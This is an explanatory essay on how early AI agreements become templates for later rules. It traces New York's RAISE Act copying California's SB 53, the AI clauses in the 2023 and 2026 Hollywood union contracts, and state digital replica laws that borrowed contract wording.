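# How Early AI Agreements Become Templates for Later AI Rules

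## How legal wording is reused, and how to tell copying from coincidence

In December 2025, New York governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill the state legislature had passed, with nearly verbatim language from a California law, SB 53. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* reported this, citing two people who had read the governor's edits, and Bloomberg Government's *NY's Hochul Seeks Narrower AI Regulatory Bill Opposed by Tech* (2025) confirmed the close match from the document itself. Both texts apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

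Rules on AI are recent, so their drafters have had few earlier ones to work from. Some of the first negotiated in the United States were the contracts that screenwriters' and actors' unions won from the Hollywood studios in 2023, the voluntary safety pledges that AI companies made that year, and state laws on particular uses such as hiring software and chatbots. Later drafters reused parts of these, sometimes in rules about much graver dangers. Judging whether that helped requires knowing what they copied and whether they could still improve it.

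### Terms

A template is any earlier text or structure that later drafters start from, whether or not it was meant as one. SB 53 became a template in New York. Boilerplate is standard wording that passes from one document to the next with little or no renegotiation, such as the "Be it enacted" formula at the head of a bill. A model bill is a draft law that a company, advocacy group or association writes for legislators to introduce. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of conservative legislators and businesses, is a well-known supplier of model bills. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Hansen, Jansa and Gray, 2018) recounts that Missouri's governor once vetoed a bill because it cited the wrong federal statute, an error that legislators had pasted in from an ALEC model.

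A floor is a minimum that other rules may exceed. American states, for example, may set a minimum wage above the federal one. A ceiling is a maximum. *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion* (Shipan and Volden, 2008), a study of antismoking rules in 675 American cities, describes how the tobacco industry sought state laws that barred cities from passing stricter ones. Lawyers call it preemption when a higher government's rules displace a lower one's. A ceiling can also be purely political, when the law allows a legislature to go further but nobody can assemble the votes.

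Lock-in means that a rule persists because changing it takes a lot of money or work, even when people know of a better one. For instance, companies that have built their reporting systems around one official form have a reason to oppose a better one.

Stakes are how severe, widespread and irreversible the harm would be if a rule failed. Calling a contract "low-stakes" is therefore a comparison, and an actor may reasonably object to it. A clause on digital replicas, which are AI-generated likenesses of a real person's voice or appearance, can decide whether a performer can keep earning a living from their own face. But if the clause fails, the loss falls mainly on the people the contract covers, and the union can renegotiate the wording when the contract expires. If a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe fails, there may be no chance to revise it, and the victims may never have dealt with the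 developer. The comparison is imperfect because a replica that has circulated online is hard to remove, so the actor's loss can be irreversible even if it affects few people.

### Why governments follow each other, and why drafters copy the words

Political scientists use the term "policy diffusion" for the influence of one government's choices on another's. Under the usual definition, which *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (Gilardi, 2016) adapts from earlier work, diffusion occurs when earlier choices in other jurisdictions systematically affect a government's decision. This defines diffusion as a process rather than a result, since two states can end up with similar laws without either having influenced the other.

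Shipan and Volden distinguish four mechanisms by which policies spread. In learning, officials look at what a policy did elsewhere. Gilardi points out that they learn not only whether it benefited the public but also whether it was workable to administer and had political support. In competition, a government responds to the economic effects of its neighbours' rules. It may avoid a rule that would drive business across the border, or adopt a neighbour's rule because uniformity has value in itself. In imitation, a government wants to resemble another government, whatever that government's policy achieves. Shipan and Volden compare this to a child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did. Coercion is pressure from above, as when the threat of losing federal highway money pushed American states into raising their drinking ages. Preemption is a harsher form of coercion.

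SB 53 was less than three months old when Hochul proposed to copy it, so nobody could yet have learned whether it prevented any harm. Officials could have learned that it was politically feasible, since a large legislature had passed the text and a governor had signed it. Competition is also a plausible motive, though it need not mean a race to the bottom. Gilardi considers the evidence overwhelmingly against uniform downward convergence, and describes a "California effect" in which a big market sets a strict standard and other states follow.

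In Hansen and colleagues' account, a legislature first chooses a policy, then decides separately how much of an earlier state's wording to use. They attribute heavy copying to a shortage of time and staff. Some American legislatures sit for only a few months every two years, and members with few aides have little capacity to research and draft bills from scratch. Lawmakers gave a similar explanation to the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative newsroom, and added that corporations and interest groups have the time to study what a proposed bill would do.

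States are also more likely to adopt, and to borrow wording from, laws that federal courts have upheld, according to *How states learn from the success or failure of other states’ laws* (Hinkle, 2016). Companies that operate across many states want the same rules in each. When Hochul signed an amended RAISE Act, the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed its alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". That motive fits New York better than a shortage of staff does, since its legislature is among the best-staffed in the country. But Joshua Jansa, a researcher in this field, told Route Fifty (2022), a news site for state and local officials, that a copied policy does better than no policy but worse than one written for the state.

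Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, offer a simple model of the decision to change policy that makes the attraction of a template easier to see. In their model a government replaces an old policy with a new one when

n × U(new) − m × U(old) > C / p

U is the value of a policy to the decision-makers, both in votes and in how close it comes to what they want. The terms n and m, each between 0 and 1, measure how effective the new and old policies are, respectively. C is the cost of finding and administering the new policy, and p is the chance that the reform succeeds.

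A ready-made text lowers C, and a text that has already passed somewhere probably raises p. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newly drafted strict rule would bring a gain of 10 on the left-hand side, with C at 4 and a 30% chance of passing. The right-hand side is then 13.3, so the drafters don't pursue the rule. A weaker rule copied from another state would bring a gain of only 5, but C is 1 and the chance of passing is 80%. The right-hand side falls to 1.25, and the legislature goes ahead with the weaker rule even though nobody believes it is the better one.

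### Four grades of evidence for borrowing

When two AI rules look alike, the strongest evidence that one came from the other is verbatim reuse, followed by a drafter's own statement of the source, then structural borrowing, and finally mere convergence.

Verbatim reuse means that the same sentences appear in the earlier and the later text, and software can find it. In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) compared about 500,000 state bills using an algorithm that biologists had devised for matching genetic sequences. The algorithm lines up two strings of words, adds points for each match, subtracts points for mismatches and gaps, and keeps the highest-scoring stretch. It matches a bill from Alaska with one from North Carolina, both proposing a "compact for a balanced budget", even though their article numbers differ.

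Boilerplate is the main source of false alarms, because an enacting formula alone can produce a match of ten words or more between bills on unrelated subjects. Linder and colleagues therefore multiply each score by one minus the passage's average similarity to 1,000 randomly chosen matches. If that average is 0.7, the passage keeps 30% of its score. Long matches are rare. Of some 225 million pairs of bills, about 43,000 scored above 1,000 before this correction, and the median score was 18. A shared mistake is even stronger evidence of copying. Missouri's legislators and ALEC's, for example, used the same wrong citation. Two drafters who face the same problem may well reach the same solution, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

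A drafter's own statement is the next-best evidence after matching text. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), for example, quotes the governor as saying that the amended act "builds on California's recently adopted framework". Such statements are less reliable because politicians have reasons to credit a respectable source and to keep quiet about an awkward one. They can also be vague. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined advice on AI in schools from 35 states and Puerto Rico, and counted 61 citations of one state's work in another's document. In 53 of them, the citing state only referred readers to the other's work. The other eight acknowledged taking something specific, as Wisconsin did with material it marked as "borrowed from" Washington. The lack of a statement proves little, because a few of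 the legislators whom the Center for Public Integrity interviewed were unsure who had written the bills they were promoting.

In structural borrowing, the later text keeps the earlier one's parts (who is covered, which duties they have, who enforces them) but puts them in new words. Kohler (2025), in *Technology Federalism*, gives an example from privacy law. Many American states now require disclosure, impact assessments and a right to opt out where software makes decisions with legal consequences for people. Kohler sees these duties as echoing Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a qualified right not to be subject to purely automated decisions of that kind. This grade of borrowing is the most open to dispute, because some structures are obvious choices. Any disclosure law, for example, has to specify who must disclose. Arbitrary features,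 such as an odd numerical threshold or an unusual exemption, are stronger evidence of copying.

Convergence is when two texts resemble each other because the same people, firms or problems shaped both. It does not establish that either drafter copied the other. For instance, all but one of the 36 school documents deal with data privacy, and Memon and colleagues suggest this may be because every state can cite ready-made student-privacy laws.

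The order concerns confidence and not importance. A borrowed structure may do more to shape a law than a page of copied definitions.

### The common-cause problem

Telling influence from coincidence is an old problem. In the late nineteenth century, the English statistician Francis Galton heard the anthropologist Edward Tylor compare the customs of many peoples. Galton objected that some tribes might have taken their customs from a common source, which would make them "duplicates of the same original" rather than separate pieces of evidence (Gilardi 2012, *Interdependence*). The same caution applies to laws. Ten states with an identical clause may have copied it from one source, so the clause does not necessarily have ten independent endorsements.

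Braun and Gilardi call it "spurious diffusion" when governments under similar pressures independently choose similar policies. This may be common. In *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (2008), Volden, Ting and Carpenter compared a model in which governments learn only from their own experience with one in which they also learn from each other's experiments. The two models gave such similar results that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments acting alone.

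Similar wording in two states' school guidance on AI may come from a shared source. Of the 36 guidance documents that Memon and colleagues studied, 28 cite TeachAI, a nonprofit that publishes a template for such guidance. Wyoming used the template word for word, and Utah and West Virginia adapted it. Someone comparing only Utah and Wyoming might conclude that one had copied the other. States often cite TeachAI alongside two other nonprofits, Code.org and Digital Promise, but the three are less independent than they look, because Code.org helped to launch TeachAI and all three co-wrote its toolkit. In a 2015 article on the London School of Economics (LSE) blog site, Jansa and a co-author reported a similar pattern on two earlier issues, with legislators tending to start from interest groups' model bills rather than other states' experiments.

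The overlap is greater with frontier AI because a handful of companies fall under every such law and lobby on most of them. According to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, AI companies and startups had been pressing for the RAISE Act to follow SB 53 more closely. The American Prospect reports that OpenAI and other technology firms had earlier helped weaken the Californian law. New York's governor did copy California's words, but AI companies had wanted those words in both states.

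If a company gives two states the same draft, both have borrowed from the company, not from each other. If the company only raises the same objections with both, and each state writes its own compromise, the result is convergence. Dates, successive drafts and lobbyists' letters can help distinguish the two cases, as can any detail found in only one of the possible sources.

### Floor or ceiling

Whether a drafter borrowed wording is a separate question from whether the borrowing did any good. Lapowsky quotes an unnamed source who feared that SB 53, a law that "was always meant to be a floor", would "suddenly become the ceiling". This suggests two rival hypotheses about early templates, that later rules build on them or that later rules go no further.

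Under the floor hypothesis, later drafters keep what the template already secures and build on it by widening coverage, adding duties or stiffening penalties, especially where the stakes are higher. Under the ceiling hypothesis, the template sets the limit on what can pass. Opponents of a stronger bill can point to the existing moderate text, and later laws match it or fall short of it even when they deal with worse harms. Older research on American states is mixed. Hansen and colleagues cite studies in which policies grew more comprehensive as later adopters added to them, and another suggesting that late adopters move less far from the status quo than the pioneers did.

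Braun and Gilardi's inequality allows for either outcome. Amending a familiar text takes little effort, which lowers C and favours the floor. But once a moderate law is in force, a stricter one adds less than it would if there were no law, while the fight over it may be as hard as before.

A case supports the floor hypothesis if the later text is stronger than the template in one important respect without being weaker in another, or if the first jurisdiction later strengthens its own law. A case supports the ceiling hypothesis if negotiators had a stronger draft under consideration, they cut it back to the template's level, and there is evidence that they did so because of the template. That last condition is hard to meet. A law that only matches its template is not evidence of a ceiling if the realistic alternative was no law at all.

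Whether a later law looks stronger or weaker can also depend on the baseline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes the final New York deal as the Californian law with a handful of changes to strengthen it. That makes the deal stronger than California's SB 53 but weaker than the bill New York's legislature had passed. Each later law should therefore be compared with both the earlier text and the version its drafters first tried to enact. Cases where federal law bars a legislature from going further should be counted separately, because the legislature may have had the votes to do so.

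## Hollywood's AI clauses from the 2023 strikes to the 2026 contracts

Hollywood's union contracts allow a fairly direct test of the floor and ceiling hypotheses, because they expire on a fixed date and the same parties must then decide what to keep. In 2023 the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios, agreed to the first AI clauses with the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the Directors Guild of America (DGA) and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA. The writers and actors got theirs after months on strike. All three contracts came up for renewal in 2026.

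### How one contract shapes the next

In pattern bargaining, the first union to settle in a round of talks sets terms that the employers then press on the others. The length of the 2026 contracts is an example. Hollywood's contracts had run for three years for most of a century, but in April 2026 the writers accepted a four-year contract. Before the actors resumed talks on April 27, TheWrap's *The WGA-AMPTP Deal Reflects a Major Shift in Hollywood’s Labor Talks* reported that the pattern now favoured the studios. The actors reached a four-year deal on May 2.

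A renewed contract also keeps every clause that nobody changes. The agreement that WGA (2026) signed with the studios adopts the whole 2023 contract and lists only the amendments, and SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023) does the same with its predecessor. The commercials contract that SAG-AFTRA (2025) negotiated is a 2016 text with amendments from 2019, 2022 and 2025. Keeping a clause therefore requires no bargaining, but a side that wants to change one has to raise it and usually give something up in return.

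### The 2023 clauses

The directors settled first, without striking. Their deal was the first on AI that any union negotiated, according to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*. A side letter, a supplement to the main contract, bars studios from delegating members' work to generative AI. As DGA (2026) describes it, the work "must continue to be performed by a person".

Article 72 of the writers' contract contains the same idea. *What the 2023 Hollywood Writers’ Agreement Says About the Use of AI* (2023) reprints the article in full. It says that AI is not a person, so AI cannot be a "writer" and its output cannot be "literary material", the category of work for which the contract sets pay and credit. The resemblance does not prove that the writers copied the directors, because the studios signed both texts and the writers had been demanding AI rules since the opening days of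 their strike, before the directors settled.

The most valuable part of Article 72 concerns pay. Studios pay much less for revising a script than for writing one. *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains that writers feared studios would generate drafts with AI and hire people only to revise them. Mike Schur, a member of the guild's bargaining committee, thought the companies might tell writers "we don't need you" before the next negotiation in 2026.

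The article removes most of that saving. Suppose a studio gives Writer A an unpublished AI-generated screenplay and asks for a rewrite. The studio must pay at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the supplement due when a writer starts with no assigned material. The AI draft does not count as source material for the credits, and it cannot disqualify Writer A from the "separated rights" that writers of original work keep, which include payments for sequels. If the studio then hires Writer B to revise the result, B earns the ordinary rewrite fee, and A's draft counts towards the credits as usual.

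A studio must also tell a writer when it hands over AI-generated material as the basis for a script. It cannot make a writer use a program such as ChatGPT to write, though it can require software that checks for plagiarism. A writer who wants to use AI needs the company's consent, which the company may refuse, for instance because AI-written passages could weaken its copyright. *AI And The End Of The WGA Strike* (2023), by the labour-relations consultancy LRI Online, argued that the contract's AI article protects the studios as much as it protects the writers. That is a reasonable reading of the consent rule, but it fits the pay rule badly, since the studios gain nothing from having to pay for a first draft they already have.

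The actors' 2023 contract classified digital replicas by how the producer obtained them. An "employment-based" replica was one that a performer helped to create while working on a production, typically by sitting for a scan. The producer needed the performer's written consent, which had to be "clear and conspicuous" and include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use, and had to pay the performer for the days they would otherwise have worked. An "independently created" replica came from another source, such as one the performer already had. For these replicas, the contract required consent and contributions to the union's benefit funds, but left the price to negotiation.

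The consent requirement had exceptions, which the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out alongside the later changes. A producer could use a replica to dub a performance into another language without asking the performer. It could also digitally alter a performance without further consent as long as the result stayed within what had been "scripted, performed and/or recorded".

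The 2023 contracts did not settle whether studios could train AI on union members' past work or license others to do so. Article 72 of the writers' contract describes the law as uncertain and reserves each side's rights. Writers could still argue that training on their scripts infringes rights they had kept, but they won no payment for it and no veto over it. The actors also won little protection against synthetic performers, AI-generated characters that resemble no particular real person. A producer who wanted to use one had to notify the union and bargain, but the contract set no price and no test for the producer to meet.

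### The actors' wording in television, advertising and video games

SAG-AFTRA took its replica clauses to other employers before the film contract came up for renewal. The network television code it agreed to a year after the film contract (SAG-AFTRA, 2024) uses the same two categories of replica and repeats their definitions almost word for word, with "program" in place of "motion picture". This reuse is unsurprising because the same union is a party to both documents.

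The advertisers agreed to more, without a strike, in a contract that runs from April 2025 to March 2028. According to SAG-AFTRA, performers must consent before anyone creates a replica of them and must give informed consent before anyone uses it to generate a performance. For each such use, the advertiser pays one and a half times the session fee (the basic payment for making a commercial), plus the usual fees for holding and airing the commercial. At minimum rates, the replica therefore costs more than the session it replaces. The contract also bars the use of performers' data to train AI without consent and includes provisions meant to remove any economic advantage in using synthetic performers.

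Some of this came directly from the film contract. DLA Piper (2025), the law firm that advised the advertisers, reports a 48-hour notice requirement for digital replicas, the same interval that film and television producers had accepted in 2023. Since the figure is arbitrary, the match suggests copying. A new clause forbids using "digital doubles" to evade the contract, whether they are made with technology "now known or hereafter developed". The film contract's 2023 definition lacked such wording and would soon need revision as a result.

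Video game companies settled in the summer of 2025, after a strike. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement* describes a consent rule that requires the same "clear and conspicuous" writing and "reasonably specific description" as in film. The agreement also seems to draw on Article 72 of the writers' contract. Both define generative AI as technology that learns patterns from data to produce content, give ChatGPT and MidJourney as examples, and exempt "traditional AI".

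The games agreement then added terms suited to games to the borrowed text. Companies pay for an AI-generated voice by the line, counting about ten words as a line. The description of a replica's use must state whether the replica will generate speech in real time, as a chatbot does, and whether it will use profanity or racial slurs. For most uses, a company cannot collect consent for future games when it first hires the performer. Within 90 days of a game's release, the company must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay. The agreement expires in October 2028.

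In both industries, later drafters kept the core of the 2023 wording and added to it, as the floor hypothesis predicts. But the same union brought the wording to each negotiation, and it had good reason to treat its last contract as the minimum. These cases therefore provide little evidence of what happens when a template passes to someone with different interests.

### The writers' and directors' renewals

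According to the WGA, the writers' 2026 contract preserves all the 2023 protections and adds a notice requirement. A company that licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system must inform the guild in writing and, if the guild asks, discuss the licence, including any payment to writers. The guild's summary supports neither the press reports of firm rules on AI training nor the conflicting reports of a task force in place of binding terms.

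The contract language is narrower than the summary suggests. The studio has to notify the guild only if an unaffiliated company pays for the licence and uses the scripts to train a commercially available system open to the public. This duty doesn't cover a studio that trains its own model or passes scripts to an affiliate. The guild can still ask about such plans at the meetings guaranteed by the 2023 contract, which take place at least twice a year. Notice is due if the studio "grants" a licence, so the guild may learn of a deal only after it is signed. Writers have no right to refuse a licence and no guaranteed share of the payment. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* called the contract "fairly light" on AI and predicted that it would make licensing only slightly more onerous.

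The guild accepted so little partly because, according to TheWrap, it had concluded that advances in AI since 2023 largely did not require changes to the existing protections. A rule based on whether a person wrote the script still applies when the software improves. Talks on AI training stalled soon after a $1 billion deal between Disney and OpenAI collapsed. The studios cited the collapse as a sign that licensing was not yet a serious source of revenue. The entertainment lawyer Jonathan Handel said studios would probably wait for the courts to decide whether training counts as fair use of copyrighted work.

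The guild's more pressing need was money for its health fund, which was running down as writers lost work. The deal is projected to bring the fund at least $321 million. WGA East's *2026 MBA Contract Changes FAQ* gives the health money as the reason for accepting a four-year term. Members ratified the contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026).

Reserving their rights in 2023 did leave the writers free to seek protection through the courts and legislation. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page the guild updated in November 2026, records its support for the plaintiff in *The New York Times v. Microsoft and OpenAI* and for a California bill on disclosing training data. A weak clause can be less harmful if it leaves such options open. If the writers had accepted a small fixed fee for training in 2023, they might now find it harder to argue in court that nobody had permission to use their work.

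The directors renewed their 2023 side letter and gained control over AI-generated footage. When negotiating a director's employment, studios must also disclose whether and how they will use AI on the project. They must also fund a programme to teach directors new skills. DGA's *Episodic Director Creative Rights* (2026) explains the footage rule to members as "footage is footage", meaning that a director has the same creative rights over a shot whether it comes from a camera or a computer. The guild extended rights it already had, which is simpler than writing a separate code for AI.

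### The actors' renewal

The actors had more to fix in their film and television contract. The table compares its main terms before and after the renewal, as the Association of Talent Agents summarises them.

| Subject | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made without a scan | No explicit protection as an employment-based replica | Same protections as a scanned replica |
| Digital alterations to a performance | No new consent if within what was "scripted" | "Scripted" means a script the performer had by the last day of performing the scene |
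| Independently created replica | Consent, with pay open to negotiation | Day-performer rate as a minimum, plus residuals where a live performance would earn them |
| Dubbing into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed on productions that start filming from July 2027 |
| Replicas during a strike | No explicit rule | No use where it requires consent and the performer could refuse to work |
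| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Notice and bargaining on a strict schedule, a test of value, and arbitration for damages |
| Licences to train AI | No duty of notice | Written notice, and discussion on request |

The first row shows a definition that became outdated within three years. The 2023 wording was based on the assumption that a producer would need the performer to take part in making a replica. Producers can now build one from the footage they shoot for the film, so they could argue that the protections did not apply. The 2026 contract applies the protections to these replicas too. It also stops producers from using a script that the actor never saw to justify an alteration.

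Some of the new terms are weaker than they sound. Producers must have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan a performer, but they don't automatically have to tell the performer what it is. The actors' notice clause on training is nearly the same as the writers' clause, with "performances" in place of "literary material". Both refer to a "non-affiliated third party", cover only paid licences for public-facing systems, and include an offer to discuss "remuneration, if any". *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks*, by Jackson Lewis, a law firm that represents employers, reports that the directors also won transparency about such licences.

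The training clause is the best evidence in these contracts that a template can limit what a later agreement secures. SAG-AFTRA had obtained a consent requirement from the advertisers a year earlier, but it got only notice and a discussion from the studios, in wording that the writers had accepted a month before. The studios may have had stronger reasons to resist than the advertisers did, since they own large film libraries that an AI company might pay for. The sequence is only suggestive without a record of what SAG-AFTRA first asked for or how the studios answered.

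### "Significant additional value"

By 2026 synthetic performers had become a public issue, largely because of wide publicity in 2025 about Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. Observers expected SAG-AFTRA to propose a "Tilly Tax", which would require a production that used a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what it would have paid a union member for the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* cites two studio sources who said the payment was a nonstarter for the AMPTP because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

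The producers instead accepted a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and stated that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the film. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain. If the two sides fail to agree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator and seek damages, which may exceed what a human actor would have earned in the part.

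The contract does not define "significant additional value", but it requires the producer to show that a synthetic performer adds such value over both a real actor in person and a digital replica of one. A scene too dangerous even for a stunt performer would not by itself justify a synthetic character, because a replica could do the scene just as safely. The actor would have to consent to the replica and be paid for it. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, sees little difference between what replicas and synthetic performers can do, so he expects the requirement to rule out most uses of synthetic performers. The producer would have a stronger case if the role were itself artificial, such as a character who is computer-generated in the story.

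The same comparison has a drawback for actors, because a replica may count as human performance for this purpose. A studio could honour its commitment to human performers partly with replicas of a few well-paid stars, while less famous actors lose the smaller roles. The definition of a synthetic performer also leaves gaps. It covers only characters that give a clear impression of being a natural performer and that no natural person voices, so a generated body with a human voice seems to fall outside it.

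Crabtree-Ireland argues that the vagueness deters studios because they cannot know in advance what an arbitrator will decide. He expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month, which is awkward for a production with a fixed shooting schedule. Ivy Kagen Bierman, an entertainment lawyer at Loeb & Loeb, thinks the process will let both sides work out the rules on real projects and make the test more concrete in the next contract. But the uncertainty also affects the union, which has to bring the case, and an early ruling that set a low bar for "significant" would encourage other producers to try. A tax would have avoided this uncertainty because it would have applied automatically, with no argument about artistic value.

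TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that 91.42% of voters approved the deal on a turnout of 19.25%. Only about 18% of eligible members voted for it, so the result is weak evidence of what most actors think of the AI terms.

### Four years without a renewal

The actors' renewal supports the floor hypothesis. The union kept the 2023 replica rules, strengthened most of them, and turned a bare duty to bargain over synthetic performers into a test it can enforce. The dropped tax does not show that the 2023 contract acted as a ceiling, because the renewal still went beyond that contract and the studios reportedly objected that nobody was using the technology yet. The writers' and directors' renewals also support the floor hypothesis, but more weakly. The writers' renewal added a notice requirement but left the largest gap in their 2023 contract open.

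Any remaining gaps matter more because the new contracts last longer. The writers' contract runs from May 2, 2026 to May 1, 2030, and the actors' from July 1, 2026 to June 30, 2030. The actors had to revise their definition of a replica after less than three years, and AI companies now release stronger models every few months. If another technique falls outside the wording in 2027, SAG-AFTRA may have to wait until 2030 for the bargaining power that comes with an expiring contract. TheWrap had predicted that the actors would need a way to modify their protections during a longer contract. They got one for synthetic performers, where each proposed use opens a new negotiation, but the rules on replicas have no equivalent.

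The writers can call at least eight meetings on AI over the four years. They also have a Contract Adjustment Committee through which the parties may amend the contract early, although the studios presumably have to agree. John August, who co-chaired the guild's negotiating committee, points out that the WGA accepted four-year contracts in the 1960s and 1970s and later went back to three.

SAG-AFTRA can negotiate AI terms in other industries before its film and television talks in 2030. Its commercials contract expires in March 2028 and its games agreement that October. Whatever the union wins there could become its opening proposal to the studios. In 2026, the union could already have used the advertisers' consent rule on training as a model, but the studios' contract still adopted the writers' weaker clause.

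## From actors' contracts to digital replica laws and other workplaces

The actors' 2023 union contract did not protect an audiobook narrator or singer hired outside it, so SAG-AFTRA asked state legislatures for rules that would cover every performer. California, Illinois and New York now have very similar laws on digital replica contracts. All three use the actors' phrase "reasonably specific description", although the bill the union first backed set a stricter test.

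### How the contract's wording entered the statutes

California assemblymember Ash Kalra introduced AB 459, which he had prepared with SAG-AFTRA, in September 2023, during the strike and before the union had its contract. Eric He (2024) reports in *With AI threat looming, California lawmakers look to codify performer protections* that Kalra wanted to send the industry a message and did not expect a vote that year. Jeffrey Bennett, the union's general counsel, said the union had planned to seek a law even if it won consent rules in bargaining.

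Kalra reintroduced the bill in February 2024 as AB 2602. The first version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2602* (2024) required a contract to "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses" of a replica. It applied the same test to terms that let a company train AI on a performer's voice or likeness, and it also covered contracts that performers had already signed.

By then the studios had their own agreement with the union, and their lobbying group, the Motion Picture Association (MPA), complained that the bill would override it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Contracts against public policy* (2024), a staff analysis from April, prints the amendments that followed. The amendments replace the demand for a full definition of every use with the contract's "reasonably specific description". The analysts write that some of the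 changes, including the phrase "clear and conspicuous", reflect the wording of the union agreement.

The words match and legislative staff name their source, which is strong evidence of borrowing. The union sponsored the bill and had negotiated the phrase, but the phrase entered the bill as a concession to the studios, which complicates the usual account of who brought it there.

On this point the contract acted as a ceiling on the law. Legislators considered a stricter test, replaced it with the contract's, and recorded why. Nobody can know whether the stricter test would have become law. The MPA became neutral after the changes, according to the Joint Policy Committee (2024), which bargains for advertisers. The amended bill passed the Assembly by 62 votes to 0, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Contracts against public policy* (2024) records no opposition in July and support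 from the record labels' association. The studios' signature on a contract did help get the bill to the governor's desk, as Kalra had told He in January it would, but the bill was weaker by then.

The rule on AI training was also gone from the bill by mid-April, so the bill was no stronger than the contract on that subject. Nothing in the record links this change to the studios' complaint. The Joint Policy Committee still listed the training rule in its summary after the governor signed the bill in September, although the enacted section does not contain it.

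### Illinois and New York

The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7676B* (2023) began in October 2023 with nearly the same text that Kalra would reintroduce four months later, including the requirement that a lawyer's licensing terms "exist in a standalone written agreement". Illinois followed in February 2024 with a bill that the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status of HB 4762* (2024) summarises as filed. In that summary, the second condition refers to uses of "the generative artificial intelligence system", but the first condition mentions no such system. The phrase is left over from wording like that in California's and New York's first drafts, where the first condition covered AI training.

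All three states then made the same substitution within a few weeks. California adopted the contract's phrase on April 25, 2024, an Illinois senator filed an amendment containing it on April 30, and New York's legislature followed.

New York's law also keeps a draft definition that California dropped. The New York State Senate's *Contracts for the creation and use of digital replicas* (2025) defines a replica as a simulation so close that "a layperson would not be able to readily distinguish" it from the real voice or likeness. California added that definition to AB 2602 in April 2024 but replaced it before final passage.

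Two legislatures are unlikely to have arrived at such details independently. SAG-AFTRA is the group most likely to have brought them from California to New York, because it helped prepare the California original and was pushing for a similar federal bill at the same time. But a New York drafter could have copied California's public text without speaking to the union, and the New York bill's official record lists no union sponsor.

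### When a contract term is void

Under the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 927*, a term is unenforceable only if it meets three conditions together:

1. The term allows a digital replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
2. The term lacks a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses.
3. Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the way the law requires. A lawyer must have negotiated the replica rights, with the commercial terms stated clearly in a signed or initialled document. A union's collective agreement must expressly address digital replicas.

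Suppose a narrator with no lawyer or union signs a contract that lets a publisher use her simulated voice in any medium, forever. In 2026 the publisher uses it to generate a new audiobook. The term meets all three conditions, so the publisher cannot rely on it for that audiobook, though the rest of the contract stands. If the contract had named the book and the languages, the term would probably have been valid even without representation. If a lawyer had negotiated her replica rights and the terms were clear, the publisher could have kept the broad grant, because the law presumes that a represented person intended to give up those rights.

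The second condition has an exception. A vague term remains enforceable if the use is consistent with the performer's contract and with the "fundamental character" of the recording as made. This exception resembles the 2023 contract's exception for digital alterations and would let a studio clean up a line of dialogue without having described the edit in advance.

| Point | AB 2602 as introduced | California law | New York law | Illinois law |
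|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description of uses | All proposed uses, clearly defined and detailed | Reasonably specific | Reasonably specific | Reasonably specific |
| Terms on AI training | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Older contracts | Covered | Covered for new performances from January 2025 | Covered for new performances | Not covered |
| Exception for uses consistent with the job | No | Yes | Yes | No |

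The Illinois General Assembly's *Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act* took effect on August 9, 2024, more than a month before California's governor signed AB 2602. It omits the exception, so an unrepresented performer in Illinois has slightly more protection under new contracts than one in California, but no protection under old contracts.

New York's text has a drafting error. Its third condition covers a person who "was not" represented by a lawyer with terms that "are not stated clearly and conspicuously". Read literally, the second "not" reverses the rule, so an employer would be better off with unclear terms than with clear ones. A court would presumably look to the rule's obvious purpose. The 2024 amendment that replaced the standalone agreement introduced the error, and the legislature did not fix it when it amended the bill again.

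### What changed between contract and law

*Assemblymember Kalra, SAG-AFTRA Introduce New Bill on Generative AI in Performer Contracts* (2024), from the Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra, presents the bill as a way to give people who voice audiobooks and video games the same protection as union actors. Kalra argued that union actors had safeguards that these performers often lacked. Non-members did gain a legal right to protection, but it is weaker than what the union contract provides. The contract required producers to pay for the days of work a replica replaced, while the statutes set no price for using one. The statutes also set no penalty, so a performer whose contract term is void has to seek damages under other law.

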